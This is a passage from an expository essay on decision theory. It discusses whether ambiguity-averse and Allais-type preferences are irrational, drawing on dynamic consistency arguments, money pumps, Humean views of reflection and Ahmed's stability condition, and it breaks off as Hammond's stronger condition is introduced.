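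Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, however, the two situations look the same, because in both the agent has the same information and gains 10 by guessing correctly. Yet the agent bets on red if the investment was cheap enough to make and on black if it wasn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring sunk costs is among the first lessons economists teach, and that the lesson remains correct although students resist it. They call it "very embarrassing indeed" to behave differently in two otherwise identical situations.

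Siniscalchi objects that the cost is a distraction, because it determines which plan is best at the start but has no direct effect on the later bet. The same reversal appears if the investment is free and we compare what the agent would do after investing and after not investing. A small change to the example supports him, since an agent who had to pay 3 and got nothing for it on yellow would still prefer to bet on black. Having lost the money therefore does not by itself change the bet.

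The bet changes because of what yellow would have paid. An agent who invested keeps betting on red even after learning that yellow, which made the plan attractive, has been ruled out. This violates consequentialism, but it is less obviously foolish than throwing good money after bad. Siniscalchi adds that anyone who gives up consequentialism does so to let such things matter, so objecting that they matter only restates the disagreement. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein can still ask the agent why a payoff that is no longer possible should count in favour of red.

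### Adjusting beliefs to protect a plan

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have worked out how an agent could stick to the plan and still choose by the maxmin rule at each step. The agent updates their probability assignments in whatever way keeps the original plan the best option.

In the investment example, an agent who has invested 3 discards every probability assignment that gives red a chance of less than one sixth, and updates the others. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chances of red and black then each lie between one third and two thirds. The two bets have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to switch from betting on red. An agent who did not invest discards nothing, so for them the chance of red lies between zero and two thirds, and they bet on black as planned.

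Both agents received the same news, so the news cannot explain why one of them discards assignments that the other keeps. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine asking the agent who invested, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?" They think that beliefs, unlike the rest of a person's outlook, should change only in response to facts. Here the agent's beliefs also depend on the payoffs they might have received and on the plan they want to keep. The procedure also doesn't help the agent decide what to do, because they must already know the best plan to work out what to believe, and those beliefs then lead back to the same plan.

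Siniscalchi rejects the charge that the procedure is incoherent, arguing that Hanany and Klibanoff designed it to fit beliefs to the plan. But he shares some of his opponents' unease and offers an example he finds more damaging than theirs.

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent can stop and receive nothing, or continue and learn whether a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1. Yellow also pays 1 in one version of the game and nothing in the other.

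When yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, and the agent keeps all their probability assignments. After the news, the chance of black can be anywhere from one half to 1. When yellow pays 1, the plan to bet on red ties for best, and a slight change in the limit on red balls would make it the only best plan. To carry it out, the agent must discard every assignment except the one that makes all three colours equally likely. They then give black and red an even chance each, with no ambiguity.

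So the same agent, with the same news about the same urn, finds the odds uncertain in one version and exactly known in the other. Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on the quality of a person's information, and most of the literature has followed him. Siniscalchi calls losing this idea "a high price to pay" for dynamic consistency. The two sides largely agree here, and this loss is one reason Siniscalchi prefers sophisticated choice.

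Economists who apply these theories more often consider only trees in which no conflict can arise. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the agent's set of assignments that guarantees this. Combining the chance of some news from one assignment with the chances given that news from another must produce an assignment that is also in the set.

The urn meets the condition if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if they will learn whether it is yellow. If there are no red balls, the chance of "not yellow" is one third. If all sixty unknown balls are red, the chance of black given "not yellow" is also one third. Multiplying these chances gives black a chance of one ninth, which no assignment in the set allows, because the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are black.

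Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that there is nothing strange about learning that a ball is not yellow, and that a theory of rational choice should be able to advise someone who has just learned this. The agent could meet the condition by adding the missing assignments to the set, but would then have to doubt the one proportion they were told.

### Explaining why people make Ellsberg's choices

The examples would be more persuasive if the critics could explain why so many people have these preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are misapplying a good habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged those odds, or may know more about them than the person accepting, so it is sensible to be wary. In an experiment where nobody can adjust an urn's contents after hearing the choice, the same wariness is a mistake.

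Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that people of different ages, backgrounds and countries have all made this mistake, and he notes that some experimenters have tried to rule it out. The fact that the choices are common doesn't settle the matter, since the conjunction fallacy is common too. It would be stronger evidence if people still made Ellsberg's choices once they were convinced that nobody was trying to cheat them.

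Sujoy Mukerji responded to the critique that some people may, on reflection, find it appealing to act on their sensitivity to ambiguity, and that the critics underrate how well such preferences explain economic behaviour. The critique does contain an answer to the second point. Models of ambiguity typically describe people who make Ellsberg's choices but solve very complicated saving and investment problems without error. If the choices are an ordinary human failing, it is strange to assume that the same people have no others. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but proposed that people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices.

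In *Rejoinder*, the last paper in the exchange, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing real weaknesses in the standard theory, which tells an agent how to update beliefs but not how to form them or what makes them reasonable. This is a considerable concession, because an agent who gives up ambiguity aversion still has to find a probability for red, with little guidance. But it doesn't justify paying to avoid free information, since not knowing which probability to use is no reason to change one's bet after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

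### Raiffa's two-stage version of the Allais gambles

Arguments of this form are older than the debate about ambiguity, and they also apply when every probability is known. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes one that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968.

At 9:00, an agent will draw a ball from an urn holding 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, they receive a prize fixed in advance. If it is white, they choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55, the agent must announce what they would choose if the ball were white. At 9:05, if they have drawn a white ball, they make the choice.

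Raiffa asks whether the announcement should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the choice at 9:05 should differ from the announcement at 8:55. Most people are inclined to say no to both. The white balls correspond to tickets 1 to 11 in Savage's table, and the orange balls to the other 89. The announcement is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2 if the orange prize is $1 million, and between Gambles 3 and 4 if it is nothing, though with larger prizes. Yet anyone with the usual Allais preferences will want to announce the certain million when orange pays $1 million, and the gamble when orange pays nothing.

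At 9:05, with a white ball on the table, the orange prize is no longer possible and the agent faces the same choice in both cases. If they prefer the certain million, they will break their word in the case where orange pays nothing, because there they announced the gamble. If they prefer the gamble, they will break their word in the other case.

An agent who breaks an announcement can easily be made to lose money, though breaking it is not itself a loss. Suppose that an orange ball pays nothing, and that the agent starts with a claim to the certain million if the ball is white. At 8:55 they pay a dollar to exchange the claim for the gamble. If the ball is white, they pay another dollar to change back. Whatever ball they draw, they end up one or two dollars worse off than if they had refused both exchanges. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and refuse the first exchange.

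The argument relies on consequentialism and on reduction, which lets the agent treat the two-stage draw as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances. Lotito reports that the economist Mark Machina rejects consequentialism for agents with Allais preferences, because a risk the agent has already borne has been consumed but is still relevant. An agent who thinks this way can remember at 9:05 that they had faced an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and take the gamble as they said they would. Someone who answered no to Raiffa's first question cannot reason this way, because they have already agreed that the orange prize makes no difference.

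### The money pump

The best-known argument of this kind is against circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

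Suppose they have a cup with one lump. A seller offers to exchange it for a cup with three, then to exchange that for a cup with two, and finally to exchange that for a cup with one, this time for a small fee. Someone who considers each offer separately accepts them all and has paid for the cup they started with.

This version fails if the drinker thinks ahead. They can see that they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with one lump and less money. They would rather keep three lumps, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second and pay nothing.

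Gustafsson discusses a version that works on people with foresight. The seller first offers to let the drinker keep their one lump and end the trading for a small fee. If the drinker refuses, the seller offers to swap the one lump for two, and if they refuse again, for three. The drinker would accept the last offer. Knowing this, they would treat the second offer as a choice between two lumps and three, and would take two. The first offer is therefore a choice between one lump with the fee and two lumps without it. If the fee is small enough, the drinker pays it, although they could have kept the one lump for free by refusing all three offers.

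The drinker's best move ends the trading at once, so the argument doesn't need to assume that they would still trust their own judgement after choosing irrationally. It still relies on several other premises.

| Premise | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free |
| Unidimensional continuity | An agent who prefers one option to another would still prefer it after some small loss, such as a fee |
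| Backward induction | The agent predicts their later choices and allows for them, at least at points they can reach without choosing irrationally |
| Decision-tree separability | What is rational at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach |
| Possibility | The series of offers could really take place |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in any possible situation are irrational in every situation |

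Decision-tree separability plays the same role here as consequentialism does in the urn game. Preferential invulnerability explains why it doesn't matter that sellers like this are rare. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. The argument also needs a limit on how finely an agent may describe outcomes. Otherwise the drinker could treat one lump with a fee as a different, worse outcome when they might have had it for free. Gustafsson allows only distinctions that it can be rational to care about, and denies that this is one of them.

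An obvious objection is that the drinker did nothing wrong, since they could not have kept one lump for free without making their later self refuse the other offers, which they had no way to do. Gustafsson agrees that paying the fee seems rational given the drinker's preferences. But the argument is against those preferences. Because they are circular, the drinker can't count on refusing the later offers and so has to pay.

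Al-Najjar and Weinstein can give the same answer. The agent who pays 1 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow is also buying commitment, and also needs it only because their own preferences will change. If that need excused the payment in the urn game, it would excuse the coffee drinker's too. Siniscalchi requires rational preferences to be transitive, so he does not want to excuse the coffee drinker. He therefore needs either another reason to reject circular preferences or a reason why paying for commitment counts against them but not against ambiguity aversion. He could say that circular preferences fail even without a sequence of choices, because for every cup of coffee there is another that the drinker likes better, whereas Ellsberg's agent can always name a best bet.

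### What follows if the premises hold

Given reduction, no agent with Ellsberg's preferences or the usual Allais preferences can both satisfy consequentialism and be dynamically consistent in every tree. Logic therefore requires the agent to give something up, but not necessarily the preferences. Siniscalchi's sophisticated agent gives up dynamic consistency and sometimes pays for commitment. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, like Machina's, gives up consequentialism and lets missed payoffs affect later choices.

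The preferences are at fault only if rationality requires both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and if reduction is sound. The critic also needs something like preferential invulnerability, because without it someone could keep Ellsberg's preferences for single bets, where they do no harm, and worry about series of choices only if a harmful one came up. If all of this holds, the agent must give up the preference for betting on black over red, the preference for betting on "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", or both, but the argument does not establish which.

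Embarrassment is not a premise of the argument that the preferences are irrational. If the premises are true, the preferences are irrational however the agent feels about them, and if one is false, an embarrassed agent may be giving up the preferences for no good reason. Al-Najjar and Weinstein need the agent's reaction because they have no independent proof that rationality requires both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. They expect people who see that their preferences lead them to pay to remain ignorant, or to change a bet because of a sunk cost, to realize that they accepted both requirements all along. But someone who understands the examples and isn't embarrassed may have found that they don't accept both requirements.

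## The Humean view that the agent's own reflection decides

On the Humean view, reason can establish facts and work out consequences, including the fact that certain preferences lead to a dominated result in some decision tree, but it can't supply basic preferences. Once an analysis has shown an agent where their preferences lead, the agent decides whether to keep or change them, and nobody else has a further standard for calling that decision a mistake. An agent who understands exactly why they would pay to avoid free information, and still wants to keep their preferences, needs no further justification.

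"Humean" is only a descriptive label here. Siniscalchi, whose argument comes closest to this view, does not mention the Scottish philosopher David Hume, and Hume's own view was more extreme.

### Hume and the theories named after him

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and so applies only to things that can be true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire doesn't represent anything. Hume called passions, choices and actions "original facts and realities", which reason can neither support nor oppose. If someone runs for a train because they falsely believe it is coming, we can call the running unreasonable only "in a figurative and improper way of speaking".

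Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, reads Hume as rejecting the very idea of a theory of rational choice. For Hume, desires are feelings, which come and go as one thought or feeling calls up another. Decision theorists picture an agent who consults a stock of preferences and beliefs, and they impose axioms on that stock. Breaking an axiom is like contradicting oneself if preferences are like statements, but Sugden points out that if they are feelings and two of them clash, it is unclear what error the person has made. Savage compared his discomfort at circular preferences to finding a contradiction in his beliefs, a comparison that would fail on Hume's theory even though the discomfort would be real.

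The modern theory that philosophers often call Humean allows more criticism. On this theory, reason still does not choose our ends, but it requires us to take the means to them and to have preferences that fit together. *The Humean Conception*, which Adrian Piper refers to in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, is her history of decision theorists' attempts to define consistency. A Humean of this kind can call the coffee drinker with circular preferences irrational whatever the drinker thinks, while someone who holds that reflection decides can do so only if the drinker comes to agree.

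Hume didn't always keep to his own theory. In discussing justice, he observed that people prefer a larger benefit to a smaller one while both are far off, but take the smaller one when it comes near. He treated the far-sighted preference as the true one and the later choice as an error, which government could help people avoid. Sugden concludes that Hume's theory of mind doesn't support calling the first preference true or the later choice an error. He makes a similar complaint about behavioural economists who explain inconsistent choices as mistakes by people whose "true" preferences are consistent. They assume a rational agent hidden inside each person, and he finds no credible psychological basis for one. If he is right, people who reflect on their preferences may not be uncovering what they really wanted, and the case for deferring to their conclusions needs a different justification.

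### Siniscalchi's argument

Siniscalchi points out that decision theorists use axioms to define rational behaviour, so it is circular to defend the axioms by saying that rational people obey them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein try to avoid this circularity by asking whether preferences are immune to introspection. Siniscalchi accepts this test but wants to apply it more strictly, by having theorists first give agents all the time they need to rethink their preferences and then analyse only the preferences that remain.

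Suppose an agent tentatively adopts the maxmin rule and a rule for updating. They notice that they plan to bet on red but would later switch to black, consider how they feel about this, and decide that these really are their preferences. Siniscalchi holds that theorists then have to accept the inconsistency. Theorists may add that they would be ashamed of it themselves, but then they are expressing their own preferences. If they call the agent irrational, they are replacing introspection with a standard of their own. They also can't criticise how the agent copes with the inconsistency if their complaint amounts to saying that the agent is inconsistent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people to feel embarrassed by such inconsistency, but Siniscalchi writes, "I, for one, do not."

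This is a good answer to a critic who keeps insisting without new examples. It is less effective against Al-Najjar and Weinstein, because their examples of free news and sunk costs apply while the agent is still rethinking. They say that people who can plan for every contingency "are unlikely to persist in ambiguity aversion when perceiving their dynamic inconsistency". Siniscalchi quotes this as a sign of prejudice, but it is also a prediction about what people will conclude. If it is correct, few agents will persist in their inconsistency after rethinking, so theorists will rarely have to accept it. Siniscalchi ends his paper by suggesting that experiments may be a better guide than abstract argument.

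A critic could apply Siniscalchi's argument to his own claim that theorists have to accept whatever survives introspection, and call that claim one more preference about how to do decision theory. Siniscalchi might not mind, since he regards most of the dispute as a matter of taste in modelling, but then Al-Najjar and Weinstein are free to have different tastes.

### Circular preferences and dominated choices

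Siniscalchi makes two exceptions to letting the agent decide. He holds that rational preferences must be transitive and must not lead to strictly dominated choices, but it isn't obvious that he is entitled to these exceptions. Suppose the coffee drinker thinks about their circular preferences for as long as they like and remains content. By Siniscalchi's own reasoning, a critic who still calls the drinker irrational is expressing a preference.

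He could say that practically everyone accepts transitivity on reflection. That may be true, but as a generalisation about people it would show only that the contented coffee drinker is unusual, not that he is irrational. Dynamic consistency would have the same standing if experiments showed that most people come to accept it too. He could also say that theorists need transitivity, since his own proof that information cannot harm an agent who is able to commit assumes complete and transitive preferences. But this need gives the coffee drinker no reason to change his preferences.

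The exception for dominated choices is easier to defend. The naive agent in the urn game gets less of what they want whatever happens, so the critic can fault the choice using only the agent's own ranking of outcomes. Ellsberg seems to have appreciated this argument. In 1961, he denied that people who made his choices would have intransitive preferences or throw away utility by choosing dominated strategies.

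Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that such agents throw away utility even if they have foresight. Their proof uses no numbers, but the maxmin rule gives a simple illustration. A fair coin will be tossed, and a ball will be drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The agent already holds a bet on heads. The agent will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black, and may then exchange the bet for one on red. Before any of this happens, the agent can pay 1 to keep the bet on heads and avoid both the news and the offer.

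| What the agent ends up with | If they win | If they lose | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads, refusing every offer | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Bet on heads, after paying 1 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the coin and the ball match, heads comes with red, so the bet on red is certain to pay 1 more than the bet on heads. If they don't match, heads comes with black, so the chance of heads is as uncertain as the chance of black. In the worst case, the bet on heads is then worth −1 and the bet on red is worth 0. The agent would therefore switch to red whichever they learn. Knowing this, they treat waiting as a bet on red, which is worth 0 in advance, and they pay the 1. If they had refused every offer, they would have been 1 better off however the coin landed.

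The proof covers any agent who would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. It works because the news links the coin, whose odds are known, to the ball, whose odds are unknown. If the coin and the ball match, bets on heads and red win or lose together, as do bets on tails and black, so the agent no longer has either preference. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails exactly when red does. If the agent then stops preferring heads to red, they lose that preference whichever news they receive. If they still prefer heads to red, they must also prefer black to tails, so they lose their preference for tails over black whichever news they receive.

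Elga and Gustafsson assume that preferences are complete and transitive, that the agent ignores possibilities the news has ruled out, and that any preference is strong enough to survive some small penalty. They do not assume the maxmin rule or any other way of representing ambiguity.

Whether this brings the agent with foresight under Siniscalchi's exception depends on which courses of action count as available. Nobody would have stopped the agent from refusing every offer. But they knew that they would accept the exchange, and Siniscalchi follows the economist Robert Strotz in holding that such an agent picks the best of the plans they will actually follow. On that reading, the agent had nothing better to choose. The naive agent in the urn game had a better option, because taking X requires no later choice. The exception can therefore count against the naive agent without counting against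 the one with foresight. But it loses some of its simple appeal, since only the agent's own later preferences put the better result out of reach. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that being open to exploitation may not show irrationality. They say that the argument also needs replies to many objections and a proof that suitable preferences without this sensitivity to ambiguity are safe from exploitation.

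### Two people who reach different conclusions

Suppose Maya and Tom both make Ellsberg's choices and study the examples carefully. Maya finds she can't explain why a payoff on yellow should matter once yellow is impossible. She gives up her aversion to ambiguity and treats all three colours as equally likely, because she has no information that favours red or yellow. Tom finds nothing to regret. He dislikes unknown odds, sees that the news turns red into a bet with unknown odds, and expects to prefer black when that happens.

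Maya and Tom both choose X over the urn game. Maya values X at 7.67 and the game at 6.67, whichever colour she would bet on. Tom takes X because he knows he would otherwise end up betting on black. If someone offered them free news about yellow before they bet, Maya would have no reason to refuse it, but Tom would pay to avoid it.

Maya and Tom both have preferences that survive introspection, so both pass the test. Their original preferences were irrational for Maya, who wanted to change them, but are rational for Tom, who didn't. Nehring, who does not defend the usual theories of ambiguity aversion, gives Tom some support. He points out that the argument can be reversed, since if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties it causes over time may be real, and people may have to get used to them. He thinks economists' ideas about belief and updating cannot settle the question because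 they rely so heavily on probability.

A Humean can accept that Maya and Tom reach different conclusions, as we would accept two diners ordering different dishes. But this doesn't help Maya while she is still undecided. She wants to know which conclusion to reach, and the Humean can tell her only that whichever one she reaches on reflection will be right for her. She made up her mind because she thought a payoff she can no longer receive is irrelevant to her bet. If that is a good reason, it is hard to see why it isn't also a reason for Tom, yet the Humean has to explain the difference by saying that it moved only her.

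### How far to trust introspection

Hume doubted that he could study the mind by putting himself in a situation and observing his own reactions, because he thought reflection would "so disturb the operation of my natural principles" that he could draw no sound conclusion. He preferred to watch how people behave in ordinary life, although, as Sugden notes, the *Treatise* is full of small experiments for readers to try on their own feelings. Asking someone whether a choice embarrasses them may similarly create or remove the embarrassment.

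Siniscalchi can accept this, since he cares only about the preferences an agent ends up with. But it becomes a problem if the same person could end up with different preferences depending on how they reflected. The economist Peter Hammond shares Gilboa's idea that rationality means avoiding regret, but thinks Gilboa is mainly concerned with axioms people might regret breaking or accepting. Hammond instead considers the regrettable consequences an agent could have predicted from their behaviour in different decision trees, which he says leads to very different conclusions. For example, someone might be comfortable with every axiom behind the maxmin rule but uncomfortable about paying to avoid free information.

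Introspection is also a poor way to identify where a preference comes from. Nehring complains that models of ambiguity aversion as a taste provide little basis for judging whether a departure from the standard theory is reasoned or arbitrary. The agent may not be able to tell either. If Tom learned to be wary of unknown odds by dealing with people who knew more than he did, the habit could feel to him like a settled dislike. A researcher could more easily test whether he had followed the argument, by asking him to predict his choices in a new decision tree. If he were surprised to learn that he would pay to avoid the news, he would have more thinking to do. But the test would not show whether his wariness was a habit, because people can often predict their habits.

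People may also have a motive to approve of what they have already done. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) describes agents who distort today's choices to justify yesterday's. In one example, Bob has bought a ticket to a game. Staying at home would make the purchase look like a mistake, so he has a reason to go apart from how much he would enjoy it. Someone who has already made Ellsberg's choices in front of a researcher may defend them for a similar reason. They would then keep their preferences after introspection partly because they had already acted on them, which suggests that people should reflect before they choose.

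### When the agent reflects

Reflecting early does not remove the difficulty, because the agent in the urn game may be comfortable betting on red before the draw and equally comfortable betting on black after the news.

Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains why neither occasion automatically takes priority. If being rational means doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective, there can be no basic requirement to act consistently with what one wanted last week, because that is not part of the present perspective. On this view, an agent could choose rationally each time and still make a dominated series of choices. They would notice the loss only if they considered both choices together.

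One response is to let later regret count against the earlier choice. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) builds on the two standards that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, and requires subjectively rational preferences to be dynamically consistent because the agent may regret today's decision tomorrow. The economists Faro and Lefort had allowed such inconsistency in a similar model, attributing it to choices that an agent is forced to make on subjective grounds alone. This is a reasonable excuse for Tom, who has to bet on a colour and cannot prove that either is better. It also isn't clear why the agent's regret tomorrow should matter more than their dismay today at what they will do tomorrow.

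An agent could instead judge their choices by concerns that last throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this approach to dynamic choice, judging a series of decisions by whether it serves the agent's own large-scale, ongoing concerns. It adds that people who change too much to have such concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistency. The urn agent wants a high payoff at every stage, and this lasting concern counts against the naive agent's series of choices. It also counts against paying to avoid free news, since accepting the news and still betting on red would have been better. Tom can agree with this and still be unable to act on it, because he will not want to bet on red when the time comes.

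### The wish to be consistent

Someone embarrassed by their choices may care more about being a consistent person than about the bets. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish to be rid of them. People can also have views about which of two conflicting preferences should take priority, and how much should be sacrificed for it.

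If the wish to be consistent is a preference of this kind, an agent can weigh it against others. Tom may also wish to be consistent but care more about avoiding unknown odds, just as someone may wish to be tidier but not enough to tidy up. This fits Siniscalchi's claim that embarrassment expresses a meta-preference. A critic who regards consistency as a requirement of rationality will deny that a dislike of unknown odds could outweigh it.

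The agent also has to decide what kind of consistency they wish for. Piper observes that, despite considerable effort, decision theorists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Savage have not settled on a formal meaning of "consistency". The urn agent might mean by it carrying out their plans, or choosing the same way whenever the same possibilities remain. If they have Ellsberg's preferences and accept reduction, they can't always do both. They could give up the preferences or decide that only one kind of consistency matters to them.

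Scholars in many fields identify a person's real interests with what the person would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. But as *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out, those conditions are meta-preferences. Someone who trusts first impressions more than second thoughts could reject them, and a Humean would have no grounds for calling this a mistake. For Hume, a wish about one's own wishes would be just another feeling, which might or might not prevail. So his theory does not explain why reflection should decide. Reflection has that authority only for agents who care what they would think on reflection, as people who ask whether they should revise their preferences presumably do.

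## A formal version of the test: Ahmed's stability condition

A person's reaction to an analysis of their choices is an uncertain sign of a mistake, because it may depend on their pride or on who presents the analysis. In *Rational choice*, also titled *What rationality is* (2020), the philosopher Arif Ahmed looks for the mistake in the choices themselves. He starts from a remark in a textbook by Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if he can hope to change it by talking to the person, and rational if it is likely to survive his "preaching and teaching". Ahmed wants a definition on which anyone who is irrational has a reason to change and could recognise it as one. He doesn't claim to capture everything people mean by "rational".

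### Choices along the way and choices among results

The main definition covers trees without chance events, in which the result depends only on what the agent does. A choice function C describes how the agent tends to choose. The options can be outcomes, such as meals, or further choices, such as restaurants.

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(S) | The options the agent might take from the set S if they had to take exactly one |
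| T* | All the outcomes at the ends of the tree T |
| C(T*) | The outcomes the agent might take if they could pick directly from everything in T* |
| C*(T) | The outcomes the agent might reach by making their usual choices through T |

The agent is rational in Ahmed's sense if, for every possible tree T,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

In words, the agent's choices never lead to an outcome the agent would have rejected when choosing among all those available at the start. Ahmed calls this stability. Both sides of the formula describe the agent's own choices, so a critic can use it without bringing in an outside standard.

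Suppose one restaurant serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and another serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. Someone fails the condition if they would pick only the salad from the two menus combined, but go to the first restaurant and order egg. They can fix this by going to the second restaurant, without changing their taste in food.

### One glass of wine

Some failures are harder to fix. In Ahmed's main example, a party guest always takes the larger of two amounts of wine when those are the only options. But given a choice of no glasses, one glass or two, the guest wants exactly one. The host will offer a first glass and, if the guest accepts it, a second. The tree is T = {0, {1, 2}}, where the inner brackets stand for the choice between one glass and two.

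Here C(T*) = {1}, because the guest would choose one glass from all three amounts. But C({1, 2}) = {2}, so a guest who accepts the first glass will also accept the second and end up with two. Since declining the first glass leads to none, C*(T) never contains 1.

Ahmed calls an agent foresighted if, whenever some options are sure to lead to something they want out of everything available, they take only those options. The guest has no such option at the party, so foresight doesn't help there. Now suppose that, before the party, the host offers to hold the guest to exactly one glass. The offer adds no new outcome, since the guest was already free to have just one. But accepting it is the only option that is sure to lead to one glass, so a foresighted guest accepts.

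The same holds for any foresighted agent who fails the condition. Suppose their choices in a tree T might lead to something unwanted, and let z be an outcome in C(T*). If they are offered a choice between going through T and receiving z outright, the available outcomes are the same as before, so they want the same ones. Only receiving z outright is sure to give them one of these, so they take z. Ahmed says informally that such an agent would pay to bind themselves, but a fee would add new outcomes to the tree, so the proof shows only that they would accept a free offer.

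### What a critic can appeal to

A critic can tell the guest that they want one glass and nothing is stopping them from having one, but their own choices will give them none or two. Ahmed thinks the guest can neither resist this argument nor be indifferent to it. He accepts that someone might understand the argument and still drink the second glass, because people can see that their choices frustrate their aims and remain disposed to make those choices. Such a person has a reason to change the disposition or find a way round it.

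If an agent satisfies the condition, the critic has no such tree to show them. Ahmed illustrates this with someone who accepts extra pain for extra money only if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the extra units of pain. The possible outcomes are $0 with no pain, $2 with one unit and $4 with two units. The cube root of 2 is about 1.26, so this person will accept one more unit of pain for another $2, starting from either $0 or $2. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, so they won't accept two units at once for $4. They therefore prefer $4 to $2, $2 to $0, and $0 to $4.

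Someone now twice offers them $2 for one unit of pain. If they accept the first offer, they will accept the second and end up with $4. If they refuse the first, they will still accept the second and end up with $2. Either way, they would rather have one of the other outcomes. But suppose they would be willing to take either $2 or $4 when choosing among all three outcomes. Then they get something they would have accepted at the start, and can dismiss the critic's complaint.

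A critic might still be able to show someone who satisfies Ahmed's condition that their choices break a principle they accept. Savage changed his answer to Allais in this way after seeing the gambles in a table, and no decision tree had given him an outcome he didn't want. Ahmed allows that "additional resources" might change such a person's mind, and his example is a factual correction about the vitamin C in apples and oranges. But a principle the person accepts is also one of their own standards, and the condition covers only what they would pick from the available outcomes.

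### Why some circular preferences pass

The person who trades pain for money has circular preferences, but Ahmed proves that someone with this pattern of preferences can satisfy the condition in every tree without chance events by choosing suitably at the earlier points. The table applies this to three trees with the same three outcomes, again supposing that the person would accept either $2 or $4 if offered all three.

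| First choice | Where the two options lead | What satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Take $0, or choose later between $2 and $4 | $0 or $4 | Choosing later |
| Take $4, or choose later between $0 and $2 | $4 or $2 | Either |
| Take $2, or choose later between $0 and $4 | $2 or $0 | Taking $2 |

Backward reasoning goes wrong in the first tree. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would later pick $4, compares that with $0, and takes the $0 because they prefer it to $4. They end up with the one outcome they would have rejected if all three had been available. Ahmed thinks their mistake is to compare the two predicted results as if nothing else were possible. He recommends "holistic reasoning", in which the agent asks whether each result would be acceptable out of everything they could still reach.

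Ahmed makes the same point about a money pump devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Alice starts with A, and on each of three mornings she may pay 1 cent to exchange A for C, C for B, or B for A. Her preferences are cyclical, a few cents don't change them, and backward reasoning leads her to trade every time. She finishes with A and 3 cents less, although she could have kept A for nothing. But suppose this is the only one of the four possible outcomes that she would reject. She can be sure of avoiding it by refusing to trade on the first morning. Ahmed concludes that the fault lies in combining her preferences with backward reasoning, and that she could fix it by reasoning differently. Gustafsson's money pump also relies on backward induction, so one can make the same reply to it.

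A drawback of this reply is that it lets an outcome the agent is certain not to choose determine whether another is good enough. In the first tree, the agent knows that they will never end up with $2, because they would pick $4 if they chose later. Yet they reject $0 only because $2 is also on the list, and would take $0 if the choice were between $0 and $4.

Preferences of this kind allow someone to take either fruit or ice cream from a dessert menu that includes cheese, but to refuse ice cream once the cheese has gone. Ahmed calls this odd but not irrational. A case from moral philosophy helps show why the other options might matter. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and have your arms crushed, or save both and suffer the same injury. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one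 child when you could save both. If you could save only one, though, doing so would be permissible. Someone willing to take any permissible option, and no others, would break a standard axiom of choice but still satisfy Ahmed's condition.

Circular preferences over three outcomes pass only if the agent would accept at least two of them in a straight choice. Suppose the person in the pain example would accept only the $4. If they first had to choose between a pair containing $0 and $2 and a pair containing $0 and $4, they would get $2 from the first pair and $0 from the second, so they could never get the $4. The coffee drinker could likewise pass if they would accept two of the three cups, but not if they would accept only one.

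Satisfying the condition may also give an agent little protection. In Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man is offered $10,000 each week for 100 weeks to accept a slight, permanent increase in pain. He can't feel the difference between one level and the next, so each offer seems worth taking, but if he takes them all he ends up a millionaire in constant agony. Ahmed's solution lets him keep his tastes as long as he refuses at some point. But with the tastes in Ahmed's example, the man rejects only the highest level of pain when choosing from all of them. He could satisfy the condition by refusing once and finishing at level 99, even though he would rather have no pain and no money.

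### Hammond's stronger condition

Circular preferences can pass because the condition uses ⊆. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, had already proposed a condition that amounts to replacing it with an equals sign:

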